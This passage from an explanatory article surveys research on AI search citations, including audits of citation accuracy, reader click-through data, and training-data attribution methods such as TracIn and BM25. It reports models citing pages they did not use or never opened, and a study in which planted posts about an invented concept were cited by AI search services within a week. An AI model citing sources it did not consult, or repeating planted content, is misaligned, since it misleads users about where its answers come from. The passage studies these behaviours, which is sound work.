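Neither measure depends on whether the answer is true. The last sentence may be correct. If page A contains a misprint, the first sentence is false but still counts as supported. A system could raise its recall by citing every page on the web for every sentence, but its precision would fall sharply. Gao, Yen and colleagues found that copying passages word for word gives almost perfect recall and precision, so they also measure whether the text reads well and answers the question.

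### The first audit of AI search engines

Liu, Zhang and Liang used these measures in February and March 2023 on four search engines that wrote their own answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They put 1,450 queries to each, including old Google searches, new questions from the forum Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four people judged the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence.

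One answer in the study repeated a false claim from Google's advertisement for Bard, that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system. The answer cited a NASA page, which reported only that researchers had used Webb to confirm a planet for the first time. Readers who opened the link could have caught the error, but the NASA address probably made the claim look more reliable to those who didn't.

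The engines whose answers people found most helpful tended to have the least accurate citations. The correlation between perceived usefulness and citation precision was −0.96, though it was calculated from only four engines. Liu, Zhang and Liang suggest that some engines copied or closely paraphrased their sources, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant.

### Audits since 2025

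The largest audit of AI assistants' answers to news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages, and reviewed more than 3,000 answers. They did not know which assistant had written each answer, according to DW, a German broadcaster that took part.

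The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attribution, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy errors affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*.

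Among answers that the BBC reviewed, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in its smaller, earlier study to 37% in the EBU study, according to the EBU report. The broadcasters have an interest in how AI companies use their work, and they judged the answers by their own editorial standards, which cover more than factual support. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures.

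In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a checker called SourceCheckup and used it on seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of its statements lacked support from the sources it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an audit of Google's AI Overviews that the company Oumi ran in 2026 at the request of the New York Times. Oumi typed SimpleQA questions into Google, saved each overview and the text it cited, and had one model judge whether the answer was right and another judge whether the sources supported each claim. Of 1,609 overviews that Google produced with Gemini 3, 91% gave the right answer, but only 39% were right and had every claim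 supported by the sources. The sources supported 67% of all 4,876 claims.

The two figures for support differ so much because an overview contained about three claims on average, and one unsupported claim was enough to fail it. The extra claims often went beyond the question, and Oumi did not test whether they were true. The 91% figure therefore covers only the fact the user asked for.

Oumi also compared overviews from late 2025 and early 2026 for 158 questions. The share of overviews with a correct answer rose from 89% to 94%, and the share with a correct answer but at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The New York Times article gives 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but by Webb's breakdown those shares are about 42% and 60%. By either calculation, citations got worse even as accuracy improved, at least on these questions.

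The audit may overstate the problem. Oumi's judge was given only the fragments of text that Google's links pointed to, and support may have appeared elsewhere on the same pages. A person checked only a small sample of the judge's verdicts, including those on 25 accurate overviews. Oumi also sells tools for building such judges. Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for.

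Citations can help a reader even when the answer is false, as one of the errors shows. An overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. Of the three pages the overview cited, a Facebook post gave no opening date, a travel blog gave inexact information, and a Wikipedia article gave both 1986 and 1987. Anyone who opened these pages would have had reason to doubt the answer, but not enough information to correct it.

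These audits cannot show how much citations have improved since 2023, because Liu, Zhang and Liang counted sentences, the broadcasters counted answers, and the two groups asked different kinds of questions.

### Citations in research reports

Research agents plan a task, run many searches and write a long report, which gives citations more chances to go wrong. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes an agent made up of several programs. A planner divides up the work, several researchers each write a one-page note, and a writer combines the notes. Each note has its own reference numbers, so the writer can easily attach a number from one note to a claim from another. The writer also has a list of sources and may base a sentence only on a page's title.

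*DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit by Salesforce, used a language model to evaluate AI search engines and research agents. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. The agents often cited thoroughly and were less overconfident than the search engines, but their reports contained many statements that the listed sources did not support.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports better results from a test of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another set of 100 tasks, taken from people's requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tasks and scoring rules differ too much for these figures to be compared. Such tests usually don't check whether the cited URL exists.

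A report with hundreds of citations is slow to check even if most of them are good. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that agents should link every key claim to specific evidence and show where sources contradict each other. A link to a passage takes much less time to check than a link to a long document.

### Whether the model used the page it cites

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers using retrieved documents. A document can support the model's answer even if the model didn't use it to produce that answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites a retrieved document stating that Berlin is the capital. The output is the same whether the model took the answer from the document or had already learned the answer in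 training and picked a document that agreed.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make it. They use the term "post-rationalisation" for answering first and finding a matching document afterwards. This can also produce an incorrect citation, for example if the model cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

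Researchers cannot detect post-rationalisation by reading the output, so they change the documents and see how the citations change. Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model designed to cite sources, and added them to other documents. When the new answer repeated a phrase, the model cited the altered document for it in 12% of cases if the document was unrelated, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

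Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control in which they planted nothing. The control mattered for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Counting any citation of such a passage gave a high rate after planting, 79% to 90%, but the rate was 100% without planting because the researchers had picked passages that the model had already cited.

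Planting four words moved the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on web pages. For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate was practically zero. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

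Other teams had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents did no better. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

Planting shows that models choose citations partly by matching words, but it does not show where the answer came from. In the Ledger example, the model may have taken the answer from the article about him both times and simply cited the wrong passage the second time.

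### Changing the fact in the source

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly where the answer came from. They adapted Longpre and colleagues' method, replacing a number, usually a year, throughout the retrieved passages. If the model still gave the original number, they counted the answer as coming from parametric knowledge.

Six open models relied on parametric knowledge in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases the researchers could classify. Within the Qwen family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion parameters). In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from parametric knowledge still carried a citation.

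The largest Qwen model kept the original year more often when the false year in the passage was further from it, in 17.6% of cases when the difference was 120 to 200 years, compared with 8.5% when it was 2 to 5 years. Some of these answers may reflect the model rejecting an implausible passage, not a tendency to ignore passages in ordinary use. The model also often gave both numbers with a warning that the source appeared to be wrong, which is more useful to a reader than either number alone.

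Abbas and colleagues found that an automatic support checker could not distinguish answers based on parametric knowledge from answers based on the passages. They explain that the model cites a passage that agrees with what it has written. This explanation makes sense in ordinary use, but not in their experiment, because they had removed the original number from every passage. None of the 35 answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave from parametric knowledge cited a passage containing the number in the answer. A careful reader would have noticed the mismatch, so the checker apparently failed to compare the claims with their sources correctly.

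A better signal was how much the passages changed the model's probabilities at the number itself, but this mostly measures whether the model could already produce the number without them. Qwen2.5-7B could do so in 220 cases, and in 191 of those its answer still matched the altered passage. Abbas and colleagues concluded that their detector was not accurate enough to use.

### When the difference matters to a reader

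Someone who only wants to check a claim usually doesn't need to know whether the model used the page it cites. A reliable page that supports the claim does so regardless of how the model produced the answer. A model can also use a page and still misstate its contents, so the reader would need to read the page even if they knew the model had used it.

The difference matters more to people who take the link as a sign that the system consulted a source and do not open it. It also matters to anyone who expects answers to change when the documents do. The shop in the earlier example extended its returns period from 30 days to 60. A chatbot that answers "30 days" from parametric knowledge and cites the returns page would pass any test before the change, but may go on giving the same answer and citation afterwards.

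## Whether readers check sources, and whether the sources are right

Citations protect readers only if somebody opens the cited pages and the pages are right. If a model gives a shop's returns limit as 30 days and links to the returns page, where the limit is 60, a customer who opens the page will see the mistake, but one who sees only the link may trust the wrong answer more because of it.

### How citations affect trust

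In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to GPT-4 and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some participants got relevant links, which the researchers' website found by searching Google for the answer. Others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

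People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one.

The researchers counted a citation as checked when a participant moved the mouse over it, which displayed the web address. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. They gave those answers lower ratings, perhaps because they checked answers they already doubted or because an odd address put them off. When participants checked random citations, the answers scored 7.55 on average, about the same as answers with no citations (7.73). Random citations therefore seem to have raised ratings mainly among participants who didn't check them, although the number of checked answers is small.

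*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants rated text from Google's AI Overviews on nine subjects, including gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding references raised their trust and willingness to share the text, and invented or broken references raised both as much as valid ones did. The effect was larger among people without a college degree and was statistically significant for only three of the nine subjects.

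The two studies had different results on whether bad references persuade people less. A likely reason is that a random address can look wrong at a glance, while an invented reference may look fine until somebody opens it. People react to some visible faults. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges were less likely to choose an answer if its citations did not match its reference list.

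*Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's votes for the better of two AI search answers. Irrelevant citations raised an answer's chance of being preferred almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients 0.27 and 0.29), and citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

Chatbots that cite sources more often are not necessarily more accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models and found no significant relationship between citing and accuracy, though a sample that small could only reveal a strong one. GPT-5 cited a page in 97.8% of its replies and was 85.0% accurate, while Gemini 3 Pro cited a page in 84.7% of its replies and was 93.7% accurate.

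Citations can help people tell correct claims from incorrect ones if the evidence is easy to see. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a data analysis chatbot whose citations use a floating window to show the steps and results behind a claim. With these citations, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. A web link takes more effort to check because the reader has to leave the answer and find the relevant passage.

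### How often people open the links

Most of these experiments measured what people said they trusted, but browsing records show that people rarely open the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. Of their 68,879 searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked a source in the summary on 1% of their visits to pages with one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

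The 1% may be slightly too low, because Pew repeated the searches in April to see which sources the summaries cited and recorded only the first three links. The summaries may also have appeared mostly for questions that need little further reading. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same figures and finds that the difference in clicking remains after allowing for several features of the search.

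Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested whether the overviews reduce clicks to outside sites, using a browser extension that hid them from a randomly chosen group. They followed 770 people in this group and a control group for two weeks in early 2026. When Google displayed an overview, 72% of searches ended without a click to an outside site, compared with 54% when the extension hid it. The extension made no difference on searches where Google would not have shown an overview. People therefore sometimes read an overview instead of the pages it summarises. Those who lost the overviews were no less satisfied with their searches.

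Chatbots send people to other sites less often than search engines do. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) examined US desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. Users visited an outside site after 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google searches. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it.

These figures do not measure the share of cited answers that people checked. Many ChatGPT sessions involve no web search, so they have no sources to open. People often click a Google result to get the answer in the first place. They can also check a claim without clicking, by searching for it in another tab. But the rate was only 12.9% when the household was browsing academic sites around the same time, and among the lowest when the household was browsing reference sites.

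People who write with an AI tool also seldom read its sources. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 people to write a short essay on a disputed subject using credible information from a chatbot. Four groups saw sources in different layouts, and a fifth saw none. When source details were always on the screen, people moved the mouse over them about 25 times each, though some of this was probably accidental. People clicked on sources an average of only 0.32 to 0.85 times each, depending on the layout. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) likewise found that people clicked to read a full source less than once per round, whatever the layout.

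Users of scientific research tools may have more reason to check. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) gives an average click-through rate of 5.5% for reports that a model rated high quality and 3.8% for those it rated low quality. If people clicked mainly to catch errors, the low-quality reports might have received more clicks.

In surveys, people report clicking through to sources much more often. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% say they always or often click through to news sources, Press Gazette reports, with a range from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas says the share is about 4% among all people surveyed across 27 markets. That figure is low mainly because few people use chatbots for news. According to PPC Land, people who click through say they do so mainly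 to verify information or learn more about the publication.

Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* that about one in four ChatGPT users in Britain told the pollster Ipsos that they click on links. A person who clicks one link a week could honestly say yes, so the surveys and the browsing records may both be right. Ross Arguedas also warns that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds responsible. The browsing records are better evidence of how often people check.

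### Pages that are wrong, machine-written or planted

A reader who does open the page may still be misled, because even an answer with perfect citation recall and precision can be false.

In the simplest case, the source itself is wrong or out of date. Ahmed and colleagues showed that one outdated document can turn a model's right answer into a wrong one. If the model cites the document, the citation supports the false answer. A reader can catch the error only by noticing the document's age and looking for a newer one.

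Evidence on the quality of AI search engines' sources is mixed. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) analysed 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025 and found that AI search linked to more low-credibility sources, and fewer high-credibility ones, than traditional search did. But Pew Research Center found that government sites made up 6% of the sources in Google's AI summaries, compared with 2% of ordinary results. Pages on reputable sites can also contain errors. Google cited a Wikipedia article for the opening of Bob Marley's museum, but the article gave two different years.

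A cited page may also be another model's work. AI-text detectors suggest that models wrote some of Wikipedia's newer articles, and Pew Research Center lists Wikipedia among the three sites that Google's summaries cite most. A machine-written article may be accurate, but its agreement with a chatbot is weak evidence if both repeat the same model's mistake. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat such a mistake as soon as a search engine finds the page, long before anyone trains a new model on it.

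The third possibility is that somebody wrote the page so that AI systems would find it. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested this on ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google's AI search and several Chinese ones. They collected 17,211 citations to see which sites the services cited most often. Of 22 publishing platforms behind frequently cited sites, they found 15 where a new user could open an account and post with little or moderate difficulty.

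The researchers invented a concept that appeared nowhere on the web and posted about it on the preferred platforms. Within seven days, eight of the ten services had cited the posts. The posts contained distinctive names, phrases or numbers that the team could recognise in answers. In the strongest case, these markers appeared in 65.7% of later replies. A language model helped write the posts, so the experiment also shows that AI search will cite machine-written text about something that does not exist.

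The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. On subjects with little competition, one article on a preferred platform had more effect than over 20 posts on less preferred ones. None of the 40 posts on the researchers' own WordPress site was cited within a week.

Companies already sell this service as "generative engine optimisation", which means getting a client's material into AI answers. Liu and colleagues paid one vendor $14 to publicise an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts, and within an hour one AI search service had cited one of them and repeated its details. This was a single purchase, so it does not show how often such services succeed.

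An invented concept is also an easy case, because there are no genuine pages about it to contradict the planted text. The researchers do not claim that planting works reliably for every question. A false date for the moon landing, for example, would compete with thousands of correct pages. Planting should work best on obscure subjects, where few readers know enough to object.

### Checking on the reader's behalf

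Defenders of citations can reply that not everyone has to check. If one reader opens the page and reports an error, others can benefit. Suppose that 1% of readers open a cited page and half of those notice that it doesn't support the claim. If readers act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* readers finds the error is

$$1-(1-0.01\times 0.5)^n.$$

If each reader independently has a 0.5% chance of finding an error, the chance that at least one of a report's 500 readers finds it is about 92%. An answer that only one person sees has just that one 0.5% chance. The report's other readers benefit only if the person who finds the error tells them, as Christopher Rudge did with Deloitte's report. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each user, so a person who catches a mistake in one conversation usually can't warn the people who get the same mistake in others.

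Specialists seem to notice bad citations. *SciArena* (2025) collected 20,832 votes from 102 researchers who compared pairs of AI answers about scientific literature. The researchers were more likely to prefer an answer with supporting citations (a coefficient of 0.155) and less likely to prefer one with irrelevant or contradictory citations (−0.154). General users in *Search Arena*, by contrast, were more likely to prefer an answer with irrelevant citations. The researchers may have recognised the cited papers without opening them, or the answers they preferred may also have been better in other ways.

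Software can check far more citations than readers can. In SourceCheckup, an automatic checker for medical answers developed by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4's verdicts agreed with a panel of doctors' about 88% of the time. The table shows how such a checker would judge 1,000 cited statements, assuming it is right 88% of the time both when the page supports the statement and when it doesn't.

| | 300 of 1,000 unsupported | 50 of 1,000 unsupported |
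|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements flagged | 264 | 44 |
| Unsupported statements missed | 36 | 6 |
| Supported statements wrongly flagged | 84 | 114 |
| Share of flags that are false alarms | 24% | 72% |
| Share of passed statements that are unsupported | 5.5% | 0.7% |

The first column is close to the rate Wu and colleagues found for GPT-4o with web search. There, 30% of all statements would be unsupported, but only 5.5% of those the checker passed, which would help even a reader who never opens a link. With more careful systems, as in the second column, most of the warnings would be false alarms, and readers might learn to ignore them. Real checkers also make some kinds of mistakes more often than others. The one Abbas and colleagues tested apparently missed obvious mismatches in numbers.

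Judging which of two answers is better is harder for software. The best automatic judge that *SciArena* tested, OpenAI's o3, made the same choice as the researchers 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate sample, two researchers made the same choice 82% of the time. The automatic judges were models from 2025 or earlier.

AI systems could also do more of the reading themselves. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) measured how often research agents opened the pages they cited. Depending on the set of tasks, Opus 5.5 opened 0.2% to 2.3% of them, Sonnet 5 opened 1.1% to 3.5%, and Sol opened 16% to 30%. An agent may have read an extract from an unopened page in the search results, but an extract can leave out the date or the sentence that qualifies the claim. In many cases, then, neither the agent nor its reader will have opened the page.

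Automatic checking answers much of the objection that readers don't check sources, but it does little about sources that are wrong. A checker that compares an answer with its cited page will approve a faithful summary of an outdated rule or a planted post. Searching for other evidence would expose many outdated pages. It would catch fewer planted claims, because a vendor can put the same claim on several sites, and if the concept is invented, those may be the only pages about it. About a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to help evaluate sources, according to the Reuters Institute, but a chatbot that relies on the same search results could repeat the mistake.

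Citations also help establish who is responsible for a false statement. ChatGPT's story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen cited no publisher whom he could ask for a correction. If a chatbot repeats a newspaper's mistake and links to the article, anyone the mistake harms can complain to the newspaper. A link to a planted post may lead only to a new account under a made-up name, but it still identifies the platform, which can remove the post, and gives the AI company a reason to stop citing the site.

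## Tracing a fact to the training examples that taught it

A chatbot that answers from parametric knowledge has no page to link to, but it must have learned its answer from some training text. Fact tracing means finding the training examples responsible. If developers could do this reliably, they could tell whether a false answer came from a false document, an outdated one, or accurate documents that the model had mixed up.

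Finding the training examples that taught a model a fact is different from finding pages that support it. Influence is the effect a training example had on a particular model's tendency to produce a statement, whereas a page supports the statement regardless of which model made it. An encyclopedia article published after a model was trained may support the claim that the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in Florence, but it could not have influenced that model. A biography of another Florentine composer doesn't support the claim, but training on it may have made the model more likely to answer "Florence".

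The most direct way to measure a training example's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the answer changes. Doing this for every example could mean training the model millions of times, so researchers use estimates that require less computation.

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied a method from statistics to estimate how removing a training example would change a model's predictions. An influence function gives the effect of a very small change in the example's training weight, without retraining the model. Removing the example reduces its weight to zero, so researchers scale up the result to estimate the effect of removal.

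The calculation uses gradients. The loss on an example is the model's penalty for predicting it badly. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. For a query *q*, such as "Conti was born in Florence", and a training example *z*, the influence is

$$\mathcal I(z,q)=-\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

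- $\hat\theta$ stands for the parameters of the trained model.
- $\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)$ and $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ are the gradients of the loss on the query and on the training example.
- *H*, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Its inverse gives more weight to changes that would do little to raise the loss on the training data as a whole.

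A negative result means giving *z* more weight would lower the loss on the query, so *z* makes that answer more likely. Multiplying the result by −1/*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, estimates how much the loss would change if *z* were absent.

The same reasoning works for a "model" that is a single number, fitted to the data 1, 2 and 6 by minimising squared error. The best number is the mean, 3. Removing the 6 lowers it by 1.5, to 1.5, but the influence-function estimate of the fall is 1. With 100 data points, the estimate would be only 1% too small.

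Koh and Liang tested the method on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and its estimates closely matched the real changes after retraining. But the derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which is generally untrue of neural networks. The Hessian is also enormous, with about 3.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> entries for a model with 580 million parameters. Koh and Liang found ways to avoid computing it in full, but Akyürek and colleagues still judged that influence functions required too much computation for fact tracing and did not test them.

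### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoided the Hessian by following the training process itself. When a model trains on example *z*, each parameter moves a small step against the gradient, so the parameters change from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the step is small, the loss on the query falls by approximately

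$$L(q,\theta)-L(q,\theta-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta))\;\approx\;\eta\,\nabla L(q,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

The dot on the right means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. The total is large and positive when both examples call for similar changes to the parameters. Adding up these falls over every step that used *z* would give its full influence, but that would mean replaying the whole training run. Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it, so the practical version of the method, TracIn, uses *k* of those:

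$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(q,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_i).$$

Garima and colleagues call an example a proponent if its score is positive, meaning that training on it lowered the loss on the query, and an opponent if its score is negative. An article that wrongly gives Conti's birthplace as Rome would probably be an opponent of "Florence".

In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the estimated change at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the real one. Checkpoints from late in training are less useful, because by then the loss hardly changes and the gradients carry little information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

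TracIn and influence functions treat repeated text differently. If ten nearly identical articles give Conti's birthplace, removing one may change nothing, so influence functions, which estimate the effect of removal, assign each article almost no influence. TracIn can credit all ten for the training steps that used them. This helps in tracing facts, because web pages often copy them from each other.

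### Dot products and cosines

A dot product depends on the size of the gradients as well as their direction, so an unusual example with a very large gradient can score highly for many unrelated queries. Suppose a model has only two parameters and the query's gradient is (3, 4). The table compares two training examples.

| | Gradient | Dot product with (3, 4) | Length of gradient | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
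| Example A | (6, 8) | 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50 | 10 | 50 / (5 × 10) = 1 |
| Example B | (30, −10) | 3 × 30 − 4 × 10 = 50 | about 31.6 | 50 / (5 × 31.6) ≈ 0.32 |

Training on example A would move the parameters in the same directions and proportions as training on the query. Example B would move the second parameter the wrong way, and has the same dot product only because its gradient is so large. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients (the query's is 5) gives the cosine, which depends only on direction and is much higher for A than for B. Akyürek and colleagues used this normalised version of TracIn.

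### Embeddings and word matching

Each layer of a model produces its own embeddings of the text it is processing. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020) used these representations to find the training examples closest to a given test example. Akyürek and colleagues adapted the idea by averaging a layer's output over all the tokens in an example, which gives one vector *h*, and scoring each training example by

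$$\text{Embed}(z,q)=\frac{h(z)\cdot h(q)}{\lVert h(z)\rVert\,\lVert h(q)\rVert}.$$

Comparing representations requires no gradients, so it takes much less compute than TracIn. It also has a weaker theoretical basis, because two texts can have similar representations even if neither affected what the model learned about the other.

For comparison, the team used BM25, a standard search formula from the 1990s that doesn't use the model at all. Apart from a constant that does not affect the ranking, their version scores a training example by

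$$\text{BM25}(z,q)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\!\left(\frac{N+1}{N_t}\right)\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,f(z,t)}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{\ell(z)}{\bar\ell}\right)+f(z,t)}.$$

The sum runs over the words *t* in the query. *N* is the number of training examples, $N_t$ is the number that contain *t*, $f(z,t)$ is the number of times *t* occurs in *z*, and $\ell(z)/\bar\ell$ is the length of *z* divided by the average length. The constants $k_1$ and *b* control how much repetition and length affect the score.

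The logarithm gives rare words the most weight. In a set of a million examples, a surname that appears in ten has a weight of about 11.5, and a word that appears in half has a weight of 0.7. Repeating a word within an example has a limited effect. In an example of average length with $k_1$ = 1.5, a second occurrence raises the word's contribution by 43%, and further occurrences can't raise it above 2.5 times the contribution of one.

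### Teaching a model facts with known sources

To score a tracing method, researchers have to know which examples taught the model each fact. Nobody knows this for ordinary pretraining text, so Akyürek and colleagues taught a pretrained model new facts by training it further on sentences labelled with the facts they express. They selected the facts that the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards. They treated the sentences expressing each of these facts as its true proponents, meaning the examples that taught it.

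The team used mT5-base, a Google model with 580 million parameters that fills gaps in text. They counted the model as wrong on a fact beforehand if the correct answer was not among its top three, and as right afterwards if the correct answer came first.

Their first dataset, FTRACE-TREX, uses real facts. Its training examples come from about 448,000 sentences in Wikipedia summaries, with the subject or object of a fact hidden for the model to fill in. Hiding different words produced about 1.56 million examples. The queries are about 31,000 sentences from LAMA, Petroni and colleagues' gap-filling test, such as "Kenneth Leighton plays ____" (piano). Each query has 83 proponents on average, counting versions of the same sentence with different words hidden as separate proponents.

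Real facts have two drawbacks. The pretraining text for mT5 included all of Wikipedia, so the model may have partly learned a fact before the experiment. The model can also infer one fact from another. For example, it can learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu. The labels usually miss such indirect sources.

The team therefore built a second dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, from invented facts. It has 5,000 made-up entities, each with a number and four spellings, such as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" and "entity-IV". Random facts link the entities through 37 relations, each with two wordings, such as "was born in" and "birth place is". The team wrote 50,000 facts into 3.19 million training examples, with two facts in each example. Each of the 10,000 queries has 62 proponents on average. The model answered none of the queries correctly before training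 on these examples and 81% afterwards.

### Candidate sets and mean reciprocal rank

TracIn was too slow to score every training example, so the team gave each query a smaller set of candidates. It contained:

- all the query's true proponents
- the 100 examples that BM25 ranked highest
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query
- 100 other random examples.

Scoring one query's candidates with TracIn took about 15 minutes. At that speed, scoring all 1.56 million examples in FTRACE-TREX for a single query would have taken around six weeks. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) still describes gradient-based methods as impractical for the full training sets of large language models.

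The main measure was mean reciprocal rank,

$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_q},$$

where *Q* is the set of queries and $\text{rank}_q$ is the position of the first true proponent in the ranking for query *q*. Suppose there are three queries, and the first true proponents come 1st, 2nd and 10th. The reciprocal ranks are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, so the MRR is 1.6/3, or about 0.53. A method that always put a proponent first would score 1. The measure ignores everything below the first proponent, so a method can score 1 while missing most of the examples that state a fact.

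### Results on real and invented facts

The table gives the MRR multiplied by 100, averaged over samples of 200 queries. For real facts, the team tried TracIn and the embedding method on both the original pretrained model and the model after further training.

| Method | Real facts, after further training | Real facts, pretrained model | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 87.7 |
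| TracIn | 48.6 | 62.4 | 100 |
| Embeddings | 64.3 | 60.6 | 99.6 |
| TracIn and embeddings combined | 58.5 | 67.7 | 100 |
| Choosing any example with the same answer | 14.5 | 14.5 | 36.5 |

On real facts, BM25 beat the best model-based combination by about ten points, even though the team had tuned the model-based methods extensively and had not tuned BM25. One change, replacing dot products with cosines, had raised TracIn's score with the pretrained model by about 33 points. On invented facts, TracIn beat BM25. The gap was wider among the top ten results, where 99.5% of TracIn's choices were true proponents, compared with 52.0% of BM25's.

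The query about Kenneth Leighton shows how the methods differed on real facts. BM25's top three results were all versions of one sentence saying that the composer Kenneth Leighton wrote a prize-winning piece for piano. TracIn's top three were about Leighton Park School, a priest called Kenneth Augustine Bray and a church on Leighton Road, so it apparently matched parts of the name too, but less well than BM25. Both TracIn and the embedding method worked best when they used only the model's first layer, which turns tokens into numbers. Akyürek and colleagues took this as a sign that much of the embedding method's success came from matching similar wording.

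The dataset counts the sentence BM25 found as a true proponent, even though it states that Leighton composed for the piano, not that he played it. The labels come from partly automatic software, and the team warns that some may be wrong.

The model-based methods' scores are upper bounds, because each method ranked only a few hundred candidates. In a search of the full dataset, any of more than a million other examples might outrank the first true proponent, which could lower a method's score but never raise it. BM25's scores are practically exact, since the candidates included its own 100 highest-ranked examples. BM25's lead on real facts would therefore hold in a full search, but TracIn's lead on invented facts might not, since its score of 100 could fall.

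### Saturation and word overlap

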